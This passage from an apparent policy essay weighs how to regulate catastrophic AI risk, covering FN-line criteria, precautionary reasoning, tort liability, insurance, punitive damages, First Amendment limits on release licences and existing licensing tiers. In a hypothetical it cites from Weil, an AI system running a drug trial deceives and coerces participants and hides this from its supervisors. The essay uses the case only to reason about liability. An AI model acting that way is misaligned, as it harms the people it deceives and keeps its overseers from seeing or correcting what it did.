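Even within one country, officials have weighed large accidents differently. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2008), Jongejan found that Dutch industrial policy gave extra weight to large accidents, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences counted every death equally, even though floods can also be large accidents. In about 2010, Jonkman and colleagues estimated that the main flood-prone area of Zuid-Holland had a 1 in 10,000 chance of flooding each year, with about 1,566 expected deaths if it did. An FN line with *a* = 2 would need a C of about 103 to allow that risk, roughly 100,000 times the value for a filling station. But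 a populous low-lying region is worth far more to its residents than a filling station, and making it safer costs far more, so a limit on deaths alone can't determine which risks are acceptable.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that FN lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions.

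The unreasonable decisions arise because only the worst point on the curve affects the result. A refinery with accidents of every size up to 100 deaths, at frequencies that follow the line with C = 1 and *a* = 1 at every point up to 100 deaths, just passes, as the chemical plant does. But the expected deaths, found by adding up F(N) over every N, are about 5.2 a year for the refinery and 1 a year for the plant.

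The inconsistency appears when activities are combined. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives the example of one system that kills ten people once every ten years and another that kills 100 people once every hundred years. With C = 1 and *a* = 1, each is just tolerable. Treating them as a single system should double the limit to 2/N and leave them just tolerable. But the combined frequency of accidents killing ten or more people is 0.11 a year, only 55% of the limit of 0.2, although neither system has become safer.

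If both accidents were one and a half times as frequent, each system would fail if assessed alone, but assessed together they would use only 82.5% of the doubled allowance and pass. Two companies that a regulator had turned down could therefore merge and get a licence.

A limit that is the same for sites of every size has the opposite problem. Jongejan notes that an owner might get a different verdict by splitting a large site into several smaller legal entities. He also describes a Dutch limit that applied to each kilometre of a route carrying dangerous goods. A 25-kilometre route passes if every kilometre just meets the limit, but fails if one kilometre has five times the permitted risk and the others have hardly any, even though fewer people would probably die in the second case. An AI regulator would also have to decide whether a limit applied to each model, each company or the whole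 industry.

Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a total, which the regulator would calculate by multiplying the frequency of each possible accident by a measure of its severity and adding up the results. Merging or splitting companies would not change the total. The regulator could still give large accidents extra weight, for example by raising the number of deaths to a power slightly above 1. A power of 1.2 would make the laboratory look about six times worse than the plant, and a power of 2 would make it look 10,000 times worse.

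Jongejan replies that FN lines can be useful even though they probably can't be reconciled with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. He argues that cost-benefit analysis is slow and expensive, and that a huge accident's effect on social life is hard to value, whereas a line at least gives a rough balance between safety and cost. This is a good defence of the old Dutch system, where officials had to justify their decision whichever side of the line a site was on, but it is less convincing when a line alone decides whether someone gets a licence.

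### Why a catastrophe might deserve extra weight

One reason to give catastrophes extra weight is that they may cause harm beyond the deaths themselves. After an explosion that kills 100 people, hospitals in neighbouring towns can treat the injured, but a pandemic that kills a million could overwhelm every hospital in the country and leave too few people to run the water supply. Strictly, this is a reason to count those further harms, but a regulator who can't estimate them might use an *a* above 1 as a substitute.

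Another reason, which Jongejan points out, is that a risk people can't fully insure against at a fair price costs them more than the expected loss. Homeowners sensibly pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss from fire, and a society that can't insure itself against a pandemic might sensibly pay more than the expected loss to prevent one.

Public fear is a weaker reason to regulate the risk of large accidents more strictly. Jonkman and colleagues observe that many small accidents go largely unnoticed, while one large accident can shock a nation. That helps explain why governments are stricter about large accidents, but if people are more afraid than the facts warrant, it may be better to inform them than to restrict the activity.

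**Irreversibility.** The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares precautions against irreversible harm to buying an option. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that when regulators don't know how likely or large such a harm is, they should be willing to pay to keep the ability to prevent it later.

Suppose a company wants to publish a model's weights, and that doing so would bring 100 units of benefit but carry a 5% chance of enabling a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm.

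publish now: 100 − (5% × 1,000) = 50

Now suppose a year of tests would settle whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefits to 90. The company would publish only if the tests showed that the model was not dangerous.

wait for the tests: 95% × 90 = 85.5

Publishing the weights now has a positive expected value, but waiting for the test results is better because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Waiting would be worth less if the company offered the model through its own service, because it could switch the model off at the first sign of trouble. Waiting would be a mistake if nobody could learn anything from the tests.

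**Future generations.** The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the largest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing.

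Counting future generations can greatly increase the expected loss from a catastrophe. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction means about 8,000 expected deaths a year among the 8 billion people alive now. If humanity would otherwise survive another thousand years, with 130 million births a year, extinction would also prevent 130 billion future lives, raising the expected loss to about 138,000 lives. If humanity would otherwise survive another million years, the expected loss would be roughly 130 million lives.

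Many philosophers reject this calculation, because someone who never exists can't be harmed. A contractualist would also find it hard to say who has the complaint. But even if Parfit is right, his argument applies only to extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. It gives no extra weight to the laboratory's million deaths, since humanity has survived much deadlier pandemics.

**Fat tails.** Some kinds of accident have a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that their frequency falls slowly as the number of deaths rises. Suppose accidents killing at least ten people happen once every 10 years, those killing at least 100 once every 50 years, those killing at least 1,000 once every 250 years, and so on. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the accident only five times rarer, so each larger class of accidents adds twice as many expected deaths as the class below it. Fifty years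 of records would contain about one accident with 100 or more deaths and probably none with 1,000 or more, so averaging those records would miss most of the expected harm.

The American economist Martin Weitzman made a more extreme version of this argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists have too little evidence about extreme warming to rule it out, so their estimates have a fat tail. He combined this tail with the common economic assumption that losing income hurts people more the closer they are to having nothing. The expected loss then has no upper limit unless the economist imposes one. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

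The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions, including that the harm grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. A society that accepted that assumption would give up almost everything to remove even a tiny chance of ruin, and no society does. Weitzman himself didn't recommend unlimited spending. He thought the theorem should make economists less confident in cost-benefit analyses that leave out the worst outcomes, and this more modest conclusion holds despite Nordhaus's criticism.

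Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends special precautions against worst-case scenarios on three grounds. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians may put off precautions without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. And regulators sometimes face uncertainty in the technical sense, meaning that they can't assign probabilities to the outcomes.

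Political delay and the failure to appreciate expected value are reasons to expect that governments will do too little even by the standard of expected harm, but they are not reasons to count a death in a catastrophe for more than any other death. Only uncertainty requires a different way of deciding. One proposal is maximin, or choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But maximin ignores everything except the worst outcome. Evans and Verlander make a similar objection to FN lines.

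### Why extra weight can go wrong

The precautionary principle has many versions. The mild version in the Rio Declaration, a 1992 international agreement, is roughly that governments shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strongest version bans any activity until it is proven harmless. Jongejan finds few if any scholars who defend it, but he thinks it is more common in public debate.

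Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Acting and not acting both create risks, so the principle forbids both. If a regulator refuses to license an AI model because criminals might use it to attack hospitals, security teams also lose a tool for finding the flaws that criminals exploit. When regulators count the catastrophes a model might cause, they also have to count those it might prevent.

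Giving extra weight to catastrophes can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a government can afford either to close the laboratory or to prevent 50 separate road deaths a year. If it weighs accidents by the square of the number of deaths, the laboratory scores a million and the road deaths score 50, so it closes the laboratory. Over a century, about 5,000 people die on the roads to avert a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic. The government might defend this choice by pointing to the further damage a pandemic would do, but that damage would have to be 49 times as bad as the million deaths for the choice to break even.

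The problem gets worse when the possible harm is vast. Someone could claim that a program for sorting holiday photographs has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to human extinction. With a million years of future births at stake, the expected loss is about 130 lives, which seems enough to ban the program. The claim sounds absurd, but nobody could prove that the chance is smaller. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) describes a similar problem. A mugger with no weapon asks for a man's wallet and promises to repay him with an enormous reward by magic. However little the man believes him, the mugger can promise a reward so large that the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet.

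One response is to ignore probabilities below some minimum. The eighteenth-century French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which such men ignore. But by that rule, a regulator would ignore the laboratory's risk of one in a million per year and yet count the same risk over two centuries, about 1 in 5,000. The result shouldn't depend on whether the regulator thinks in years or centuries. A company could also split one risk into several that each fall below the minimum, a problem shared by the rights theories discussed earlier.

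Estimates of very small probabilities are also unreliable. Jonkman and colleagues report that, for rare industrial accidents, the contours of equal risk on a map could shift by orders of magnitude depending on the model and the engineers' judgement. This caused so much trouble for licensing that the Dutch government prescribed a single model. Applicants' results then became more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate, and analysts had less freedom to account for the features of a particular site.

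Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), explain why a reported probability can be much too low. Suppose a safety study puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the study contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000.

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million

The chance of a disaster is therefore about a hundred times higher than the study reported, almost entirely because the study might be wrong. This unreliability is no reason to treat small probabilities as zero, but it does limit what a licensing rule can reasonably demand. If no study can credibly show a risk below one in a billion a year, then no activity that could kill more than about 1,000 people can credibly be shown to meet the Dutch limit, and the graded limit would in effect ban all such activities.

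### How much evidence to require

The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, as in counterterrorism. His book *Laws of Fear* proposes a narrow Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the most serious risks, along with close attention to costs and benefits. Jongejan advises politicians not to use the precautionary principle at all, but agrees that it is sometimes reasonable to act before anyone has proved harm.

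Some defenders of precaution also exclude speculative disasters. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and face alternatives with unacceptable outcomes. He adds that the outcomes they consider must be realistic.

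A regulator could make "realistic" more precise by asking for a specific sequence of events that leads to the catastrophe, with some evidence for each step. The laboratory would meet this standard because dangerous viruses have escaped from laboratories before. In 2004, for instance, researchers caught SARS at a laboratory in Beijing and infected other people. The photo sorter wouldn't meet it because nobody can say how sorting photographs would lead to extinction. The bipartisan American draft of June 2026 has a much looser filter, covering only "foreseeable" risks.

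A strict standard of evidence would also exclude some real dangers, because the first disaster of its kind has no precedent. It therefore makes sense to require less evidence for minor precautions than for burdensome ones. A plausible account of how a model could help to cause a pandemic might be enough to require its developer to test for that ability. Blocking the model's release should require more, such as test results showing that it can give that help. The regulator can require less evidence to block the release of open weights, because it can reverse a mistaken refusal the next year but can't undo a mistaken release.

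## When is permission in advance better than liability afterwards?

Instead of licensing a dangerous activity, a government can let anyone start and make whoever causes harm pay for it. The prospect of a large bill gives companies a reason to take care, and no one has to wait for an official to read an application.

### The Hand formula

Courts already take probability and severity into account when they decide who pays. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a badly secured barge drifted away from a pier and damaged several other boats. The American judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on how likely the barge was to break away, how serious the damage would be if it did, and how burdensome the precautions were. Legal economists turned this into a formula. If B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the loss it would prevent and L is the size of that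 loss, then failing to take the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

Suppose a stronger mooring costs $2,000 and would prevent a 1 in 20 chance of $100,000 in damage. The expected loss is $5,000, so an owner who doesn't buy the mooring is negligent and has to pay for any damage to other boats. If the mooring cost $8,000, he could reasonably do without it, and the other boat owners would bear any loss.

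An owner who expects a court to reason this way will buy the $2,000 mooring without being told to, and no regulator has to know anything about moorings. His incentive to take precautions also rises with the probability and severity of harm, as supporters of graded licensing want it to do under their tiers. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, uses these incentives to argue for governing AI mainly through tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation.

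In real trials, American judges don't give jurors the formula. Jurors decide what an ordinarily careful person would have done. Research suggests that they give the cost of precautions less weight than the formula does and rely heavily on custom. AI developers have had little time to establish customs, so a jury would have less to go on than in a case about barges.

### Shavell's comparison

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; published in a law journal in 1984) is still the standard account of when liability works better than safety regulation. It compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

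It matters who knows more about the risks, because companies choose their own precautions under liability, whereas officials choose them under regulation. An AI developer has trained the model and seen its test results, which favours liability. But the government may know more about particular dangers. Smith points out that the US Department of Energy handles nuclear weapons secrets, and testers may need those secrets to find out whether a model can reveal them.

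A company that expects to escape a lawsuit has less reason to be careful. After the ransomware attack described earlier, the stroke patient's family might never learn which model the gang had used. If the gang ran a downloaded copy, the developer would have no record of the attack either. If one victim in four sued successfully, a developer that cared only about money would take only a quarter of the harm into account.

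Administrative costs usually favour liability, because courts act only after something has gone wrong, while a licensing office has to review harmless applications too. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewing 1,000 AI systems costs $500,000 each and identifies the two that would have caused an accident. The total cost of $500 million is far more than the damage prevented if each accident would have done $10 million of damage, but far less if each would have done $10 billion.

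Shavell concluded that societies had mostly chosen sensibly in leaving the typical accident to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment directly. But *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally better than relying on either. In the model, regulators set imperfect rules because they know too little about the risk, and liability gives companies imperfect incentives because some will escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

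### When the company can't pay

For catastrophic risks, ability to pay is the most important of the four points. Suppose an AI company with $10 billion in assets plans to release a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss.

expected loss to society: 1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million

expected payment by the company: 1/10,000 × $10 billion = $1 million

A precaution that would eliminate the risk costs $5 million. By the Hand formula, skipping it is plainly negligent, because $5 million is less than the $100 million in expected harm. But the company would spend $5 million to save itself $1 million in expected losses, so if it cares only about money, it will skip the precaution. If the disaster then happens, a court can find the company negligent, but the victims will recover about one cent for every dollar they lost. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

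The problem depends on how severe the harm is, which expected harm alone does not show. The same company creates each risk below, and each has an expected loss of $100 million.

| Loss if it happens | Probability | Expected loss | Company's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 100 | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $10 million |
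| $1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $1 million |

Liability gives the company the right incentive for losses of up to $10 billion, and an increasingly weak one above that. This is a reason to regulate rare catastrophes more strictly than common accidents with the same expected harm, even for someone who counts every death equally. It also suggests that a licensing tier might begin roughly where the possible loss exceeds what the company could pay. That point would differ between companies, since a start-up with $10 million in assets could reach it with a model whose possible damage a large company could easily pay for.

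The example exaggerates the role of money in executives' decisions, because they have other reasons to avoid killing people, and few would want to destroy their own company. But it may also overstate how much the company could pay. Much of an AI company's market value consists of profits that investors expect in the future, and these expectations might collapse after a disaster, when the victims would need the money.

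The judgment-proof problem is a reason to act before harm occurs, but not necessarily to require a licence. A law could instead require the $5 million precaution and fine any company that skipped it $10 million, which this company could afford. That works if lawmakers know which precaution to require and inspectors can catch violations in time. A licence has an advantage when the right precautions differ from model to model, or when the dangerous step can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights.

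### Can liability be repaired?

Strict liability makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks to others even when people take care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from dynamite. He thinks the same rule should apply to developing frontier AI.

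One advantage of strict liability is that a court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care would have been, which is difficult when the technology is new. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for better precautions, because they pay for every accident they fail to prevent. Under a negligence rule, a company that follows established safety practices will usually be safe from lawsuits, so it gains little by inventing new ones. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worried that strict liability would hinder innovation. Weil replies that it should discourage only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits, and that the government can directly subsidise any benefits AI companies create but can't charge for.

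But strict liability doesn't help much with the trillion-dollar loss. The company was already going to lose the lawsuit. It can still pay only $10 billion, so its expected payment is still $1 million.

Compulsory insurance does better. Suppose the law required the company to carry $100 billion of cover. The insurer would expect to pay out $10 million and would charge at least that much. It would charge far less if the company took the $5 million precaution, so the company would take it. Insurance can therefore be useful without covering the whole trillion dollars, and in this example $50 billion would be just enough.

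Weil would make the required insurance cover rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy this insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy the model. He admits that this is partly regulation in advance. The scheme resembles a graded licence that an insurer issues instead of a government. The insurer has good reason to estimate the risk carefully because its own money is at stake, but only up to the limit of the policy. It also has no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

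The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear power plants, is the best-known arrangement for an industry that might cause more damage than it could pay for. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the act encouraged private investment by capping each plant's liability for an accident. In return, reactor owners must accept all liability to the public and give up most of their legal defences, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018).

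Compensation comes in two layers. The owner of each plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, whichever plant had the accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at about $15.5 billion, before a possible 5% surcharge.

95 × $158 million + $500 million ≈ $15.5 billion

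The pool ensures that victims get far more than they could recover from a bankrupt plant, and gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at the other plants. But the public bears any loss above the cap. If an AI industry had the same arrangement, the expected payment for the trillion-dollar disaster would be $1.55 million across the whole industry, still too little to justify a $5 million precaution. The cap matters less in the nuclear industry because the government also licenses the plants and regulates their safety. Price-Anderson is therefore a weak precedent for replacing licences with insurance.

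Weil opposes copying the nuclear model for AI. He argues that engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, so regulators can write adequate rules for them, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He therefore wants developers to bear as much of the catastrophic risk as possible. This is a good argument against capping liability, but it is less persuasive against licensing, since a regulator that doesn't know how to make a system safe can still refuse to allow it.

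In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. His most original proposal is to make companies pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble recruiting volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing an average of $1 trillion.

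0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive another $20 million, so that the company pays for the risk it took as well as the harm it did. A company with $10 billion in assets could afford these payments but not the cost of the catastrophe.

The punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary ones, and American courts have been reluctant to approve high multiples. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove here. State courts or legislatures could change those rules, but someone would still have to estimate the 0.2%. Weil answers that regulators need such estimates too, and that a jury makes its estimate later, after seeing how the system failed.

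A deeper difficulty is that a dangerous system might not cause a small accident first. If only one such deployment in ten produced that warning, a company would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. A court could correct for this by multiplying the award by ten, but the company could not pay $20 billion, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Weil concedes that his proposal works poorly if warnings are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect that.

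Weil also concedes that tort law cannot reach some harms. If Meta published a model's weights and terrorists used them to build a biological weapon, a court might hold Meta liable. But if Chinese developers learned from the weights, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and an OpenAI system then hurt someone, no court would plausibly hold Meta liable. Weil thinks this may justify regulating open weights directly. So even on his view, there is a case for setting rules in advance where a release is hardest to reverse.

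### Malgieri and Pasquale's case for licensing

Most of the arguments so far concern disasters. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, want licences for a much wider range of systems, including those that companies use to choose employees and decide who gets a loan. They would presume a high-risk system unlawful until its developer had shown it to be secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. The developer would also have to publish its justification, or a summary of it, so that outsiders could challenge it.

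A company that unfairly rejects job applicants can usually afford to compensate them, so the judgment-proof problem rarely applies. But the applicants may never find out that they were treated unfairly. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that AI systems are often so opaque that the abuses which come to light are only a small part of the total. Lawsuits take years, companies have far more resources than the authorities that supervise them, and companies can treat a small fine as a business expense. In Shavell's terms, their case rests mainly on the low chance of a successful lawsuit.

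Malgieri and Pasquale add that banning a product after people have come to depend on it can cause new harm. In early 2023 the Italian data protection authority acted against Replika, a chatbot that many people treated as a companion, and then against ChatGPT. Some users were distressed to lose access. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but that a decision before the products spread would have spared it a choice between two harms. This is a reasonable argument for early review, though a licence wouldn't remove the problem. If a regulator licensed a companion chatbot and later withdrew the licence because of a serious fault, users would be just as upset.

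The larger objection is that, under a presumption of unlawfulness, thousands of harmless systems would have to wait for approval. Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, for instance systems that affect more than a million people, and extend the requirements gradually. They don't want to exempt small companies altogether, because a start-up that scores students or sorts people by their biometric data may do serious harm. They would use licence fees to help pay for the regulator.

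For many of these systems, a less burdensome rule might be enough. A law could make employers tell applicants when software has rejected them, and let independent auditors check the software for discrimination. Victims would then be more likely to sue, and no one would need a licence. Malgieri and Pasquale reasonably doubt that ordinary people have time to pursue every company that uses AI to judge them, but auditors and regulators could do this for them. The case for permission in advance is much stronger for a model that could cause an irreversible catastrophe than for a hiring program whose mistakes a company can correct and pay for.

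### The gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability

The United States Constitution may prevent the government from acting on these conclusions, at least where AI counts as speech. In 1950 Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, heard an appeal by leaders of the American Communist Party who had been convicted of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Hand asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction on speech. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), and its leading opinion adopted his test.

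This is the Hand formula again, with the lost speech as the burden of the precaution, and it is very close to the principle behind graded licensing. It is weak in politics because a government can nearly always describe an evil terrible enough to justify silencing its opponents, even if the evil is unlikely. A violent revolution, for example, would be so bad that even a small chance of one could justify suppressing a great deal of speech.

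In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and set a much stricter test. A state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it, so the severity of a harm no longer makes up for its remoteness.

If courts applied *Brandenburg* to AI models, the government could rarely block a model's release because of what someone might do with it a year later. But *Brandenburg* was about advocacy, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether working instructions for an attack must also pose an imminent danger before the government can restrict them. Some 2026 AI bills contain their own imminence tests.

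### Is a release licence a prior restraint?

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from communicating instead of punishing them afterwards. For speech, the law thus prefers punishment afterwards, the opposite of what Shavell's analysis recommends for large risks. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, read that case as requiring the government to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a trial court did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

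Mark and Scher think a ban on publishing AI research would face this very demanding standard. They would classify a licence requirement for releasing a model as an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if the licensing system has enough safeguards. The standards for granting a licence must be clear, the agency must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal.

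That last safeguard is a problem for AI licensing, because a licence normally puts the burden of proof on the applicant. If releasing a model is speech and the full safeguards apply, the agency would have to prove that the model is unacceptable. It couldn't refuse a licence just because the evidence was inconclusive, as it may usually be for a new frontier model.

Much therefore depends on whether releasing a model is speech. People most often cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Encryption software was subject to export controls, so he needed the State Department's permission to share it. The department refused permission for both the source code and a paper describing how the program worked, and Bernstein sued.

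*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts how a federal trial court held that Snuffle's source code was speech and that the licensing requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed on narrower grounds. It reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations, and that source code doesn't lose its protection because it also runs on a computer. The panel expressly did not decide whether object code, the ones and zeros that the computer executes, is protected too. The full appeals court then withdrew the opinion to hear the case again, but the government settled first. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, although other courts have relied on its reasoning.

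Rozenshtein thinks this reasoning doesn't protect a model's weights. They are billions of numbers that control what a computer does, and even an expert can't learn much by reading them. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If it did, robbing a bank would be speech too, because it is a good way to show someone how to do it. Mark and Scher also compare weights to object code, but they expect courts to protect the algorithms that people write to train and run a model.

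The opposing argument begins with users' right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has often protected whatever the source, as Barthold (2026) points out in *AI + 1A*. In 1965, the Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In 1959, it held that a burden on a bookseller would become a burden on the public, because he would stock fewer books. Barthold also argues that developers make editorial choices, as newspapers do, when they select training data and decide what a model won't say. He mainly discusses laws that control a model's answers, but refusing to license a model would keep all its answers from reaching anyone.

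Rozenshtein accepts part of this. He agrees that the government couldn't ban a video game just because its object code isn't speech, and that it might violate users' rights by keeping them from a model. But he replies that most people use AI through a company's own service and don't need the weights. That reply works well for a licence that covers only open weights, but not for a licence to offer the model at all, because people who were refused the service would have no other way to use that model.

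Even if releasing a model is speech, the government may still be able to regulate it. Courts apply "intermediate scrutiny" to rules that don't depend on what someone says, such as limits on when and where people may hold a parade. These rules must be substantially related to an important government interest. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" to rules that do depend on content, and very few laws pass that test because it requires them to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

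Malgieri and Pasquale compare AI licences to parade permits, and expect courts to apply intermediate scrutiny to a carefully designed system. A 2001 federal appeals ruling gives them some support. The court accepted that source code for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a judge's ban on distributing it because the ban concerned what the program did. A licence based on whether a model can break into computers might get intermediate scrutiny for the same reason. A licence that depended on whether the model would describe how to make a biological weapon looks more like a rule about content, because the test consists of reading the model's answers.

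Mark and Scher think such a licence could survive even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations. The government didn't have to show that an attack was imminent. Preventing terrorists from acquiring biological weapons is at least as compelling an aim, though Mark and Scher expect judges to be more sceptical about AI systems escaping human control. The comparison is imperfect because the law in *Holder* concerned help for particular organisations, whereas a developer that releases a model usually offers it to everyone. The research group that supervised Mark and Scher's paper also describes the paper as a starting point.

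The Supreme Court has not decided whether model weights or AI outputs are speech. In a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal trial judge was not ready to accept that a chatbot's words were protected, but the parties later settled. In June 2026 Defense Distributed, which publishes files for making guns on 3D printers, was preparing to ask the Supreme Court when computer files count as speech. Rules weaker than licensing can also be challenged. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test of whether a state can make AI companies disclose information.

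The federal government has begun to influence releases without a licensing law. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites a report that the Trump administration cleared a wider launch in July. The White House says it finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models on August 1. Protect Democracy sued in September to obtain details of the framework and the legal authority behind it, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). A company that agrees to wait may have nothing to challenge in court. If officials can in practice delay a release, an unpublished framework gives the company less protection than a licensing law with clear standards, a deadline and a right of appeal.

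## How do existing licensing systems grade dangerous activities?

Governments already run licensing systems with published standards for several dangerous activities. Regulators of airliners, nuclear reactors and rockets estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, then compare the estimate with a limit. Regulators mostly sort medical devices, pathogens and young drivers into categories by hazard, without calculating a probability for each case.

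| System | What the regulator grades | Evidence | What changes from tier to tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation (US) | Each way an aircraft system can fail, by its effect | Manufacturer's safety analysis, failure rates of parts, tests, service history | Allowed probability, from about 1 in 1,000 per flight hour (minor) to 1 in a billion (catastrophic); depth of analysis |
| Nuclear power (UK) | Yearly risk of death to an individual; yearly risk of an accident killing 100 or more | Operator's safety case | For the public, above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable; below 1 in a million, the regulator stops pressing for improvements |
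| Commercial space launch (US) | Casualties expected among the public, and risk to the most exposed person | Chance of failure, path of debris, population below | At most 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, and 1 in a million for any individual; stronger controls where one failure could hurt many people |
| Medical devices (US) | Type of device and its intended use | Comparison with a device already on sale (most of class II); usually clinical data (class III) | Basic rules for class I, extra standards for class II, full approval for class III |
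| Pathogens (US) | The organism and the work done with it | How it spreads, how ill it makes people, whether a treatment exists | Laboratory design and training at biosafety levels 1 to 4; registration and staff checks for listed agents |
| Young drivers (US states) | Age and experience | Months on a permit, supervised practice, driving tests | When, and with whom, a teenager may drive |

### One in a billion

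Before an airline can fly a new model of airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design. The manufacturer works out how each system could fail and puts each failure into one of five classes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) matches the classes with these limits:

- No safety effect, such as a broken entertainment screen: no limit.
- Minor, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload: about 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.
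- Major, such as a significant loss of safety margins, possibly with injuries: 1 in 100,000.
- Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injury to a few people: 1 in 10 million.
- Catastrophic, meaning multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft: 1 in a billion.

The last figure dates from the 1960s, when British officials were certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. System failures should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Checking every failure against a shared total was impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways of failing catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total.

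1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion

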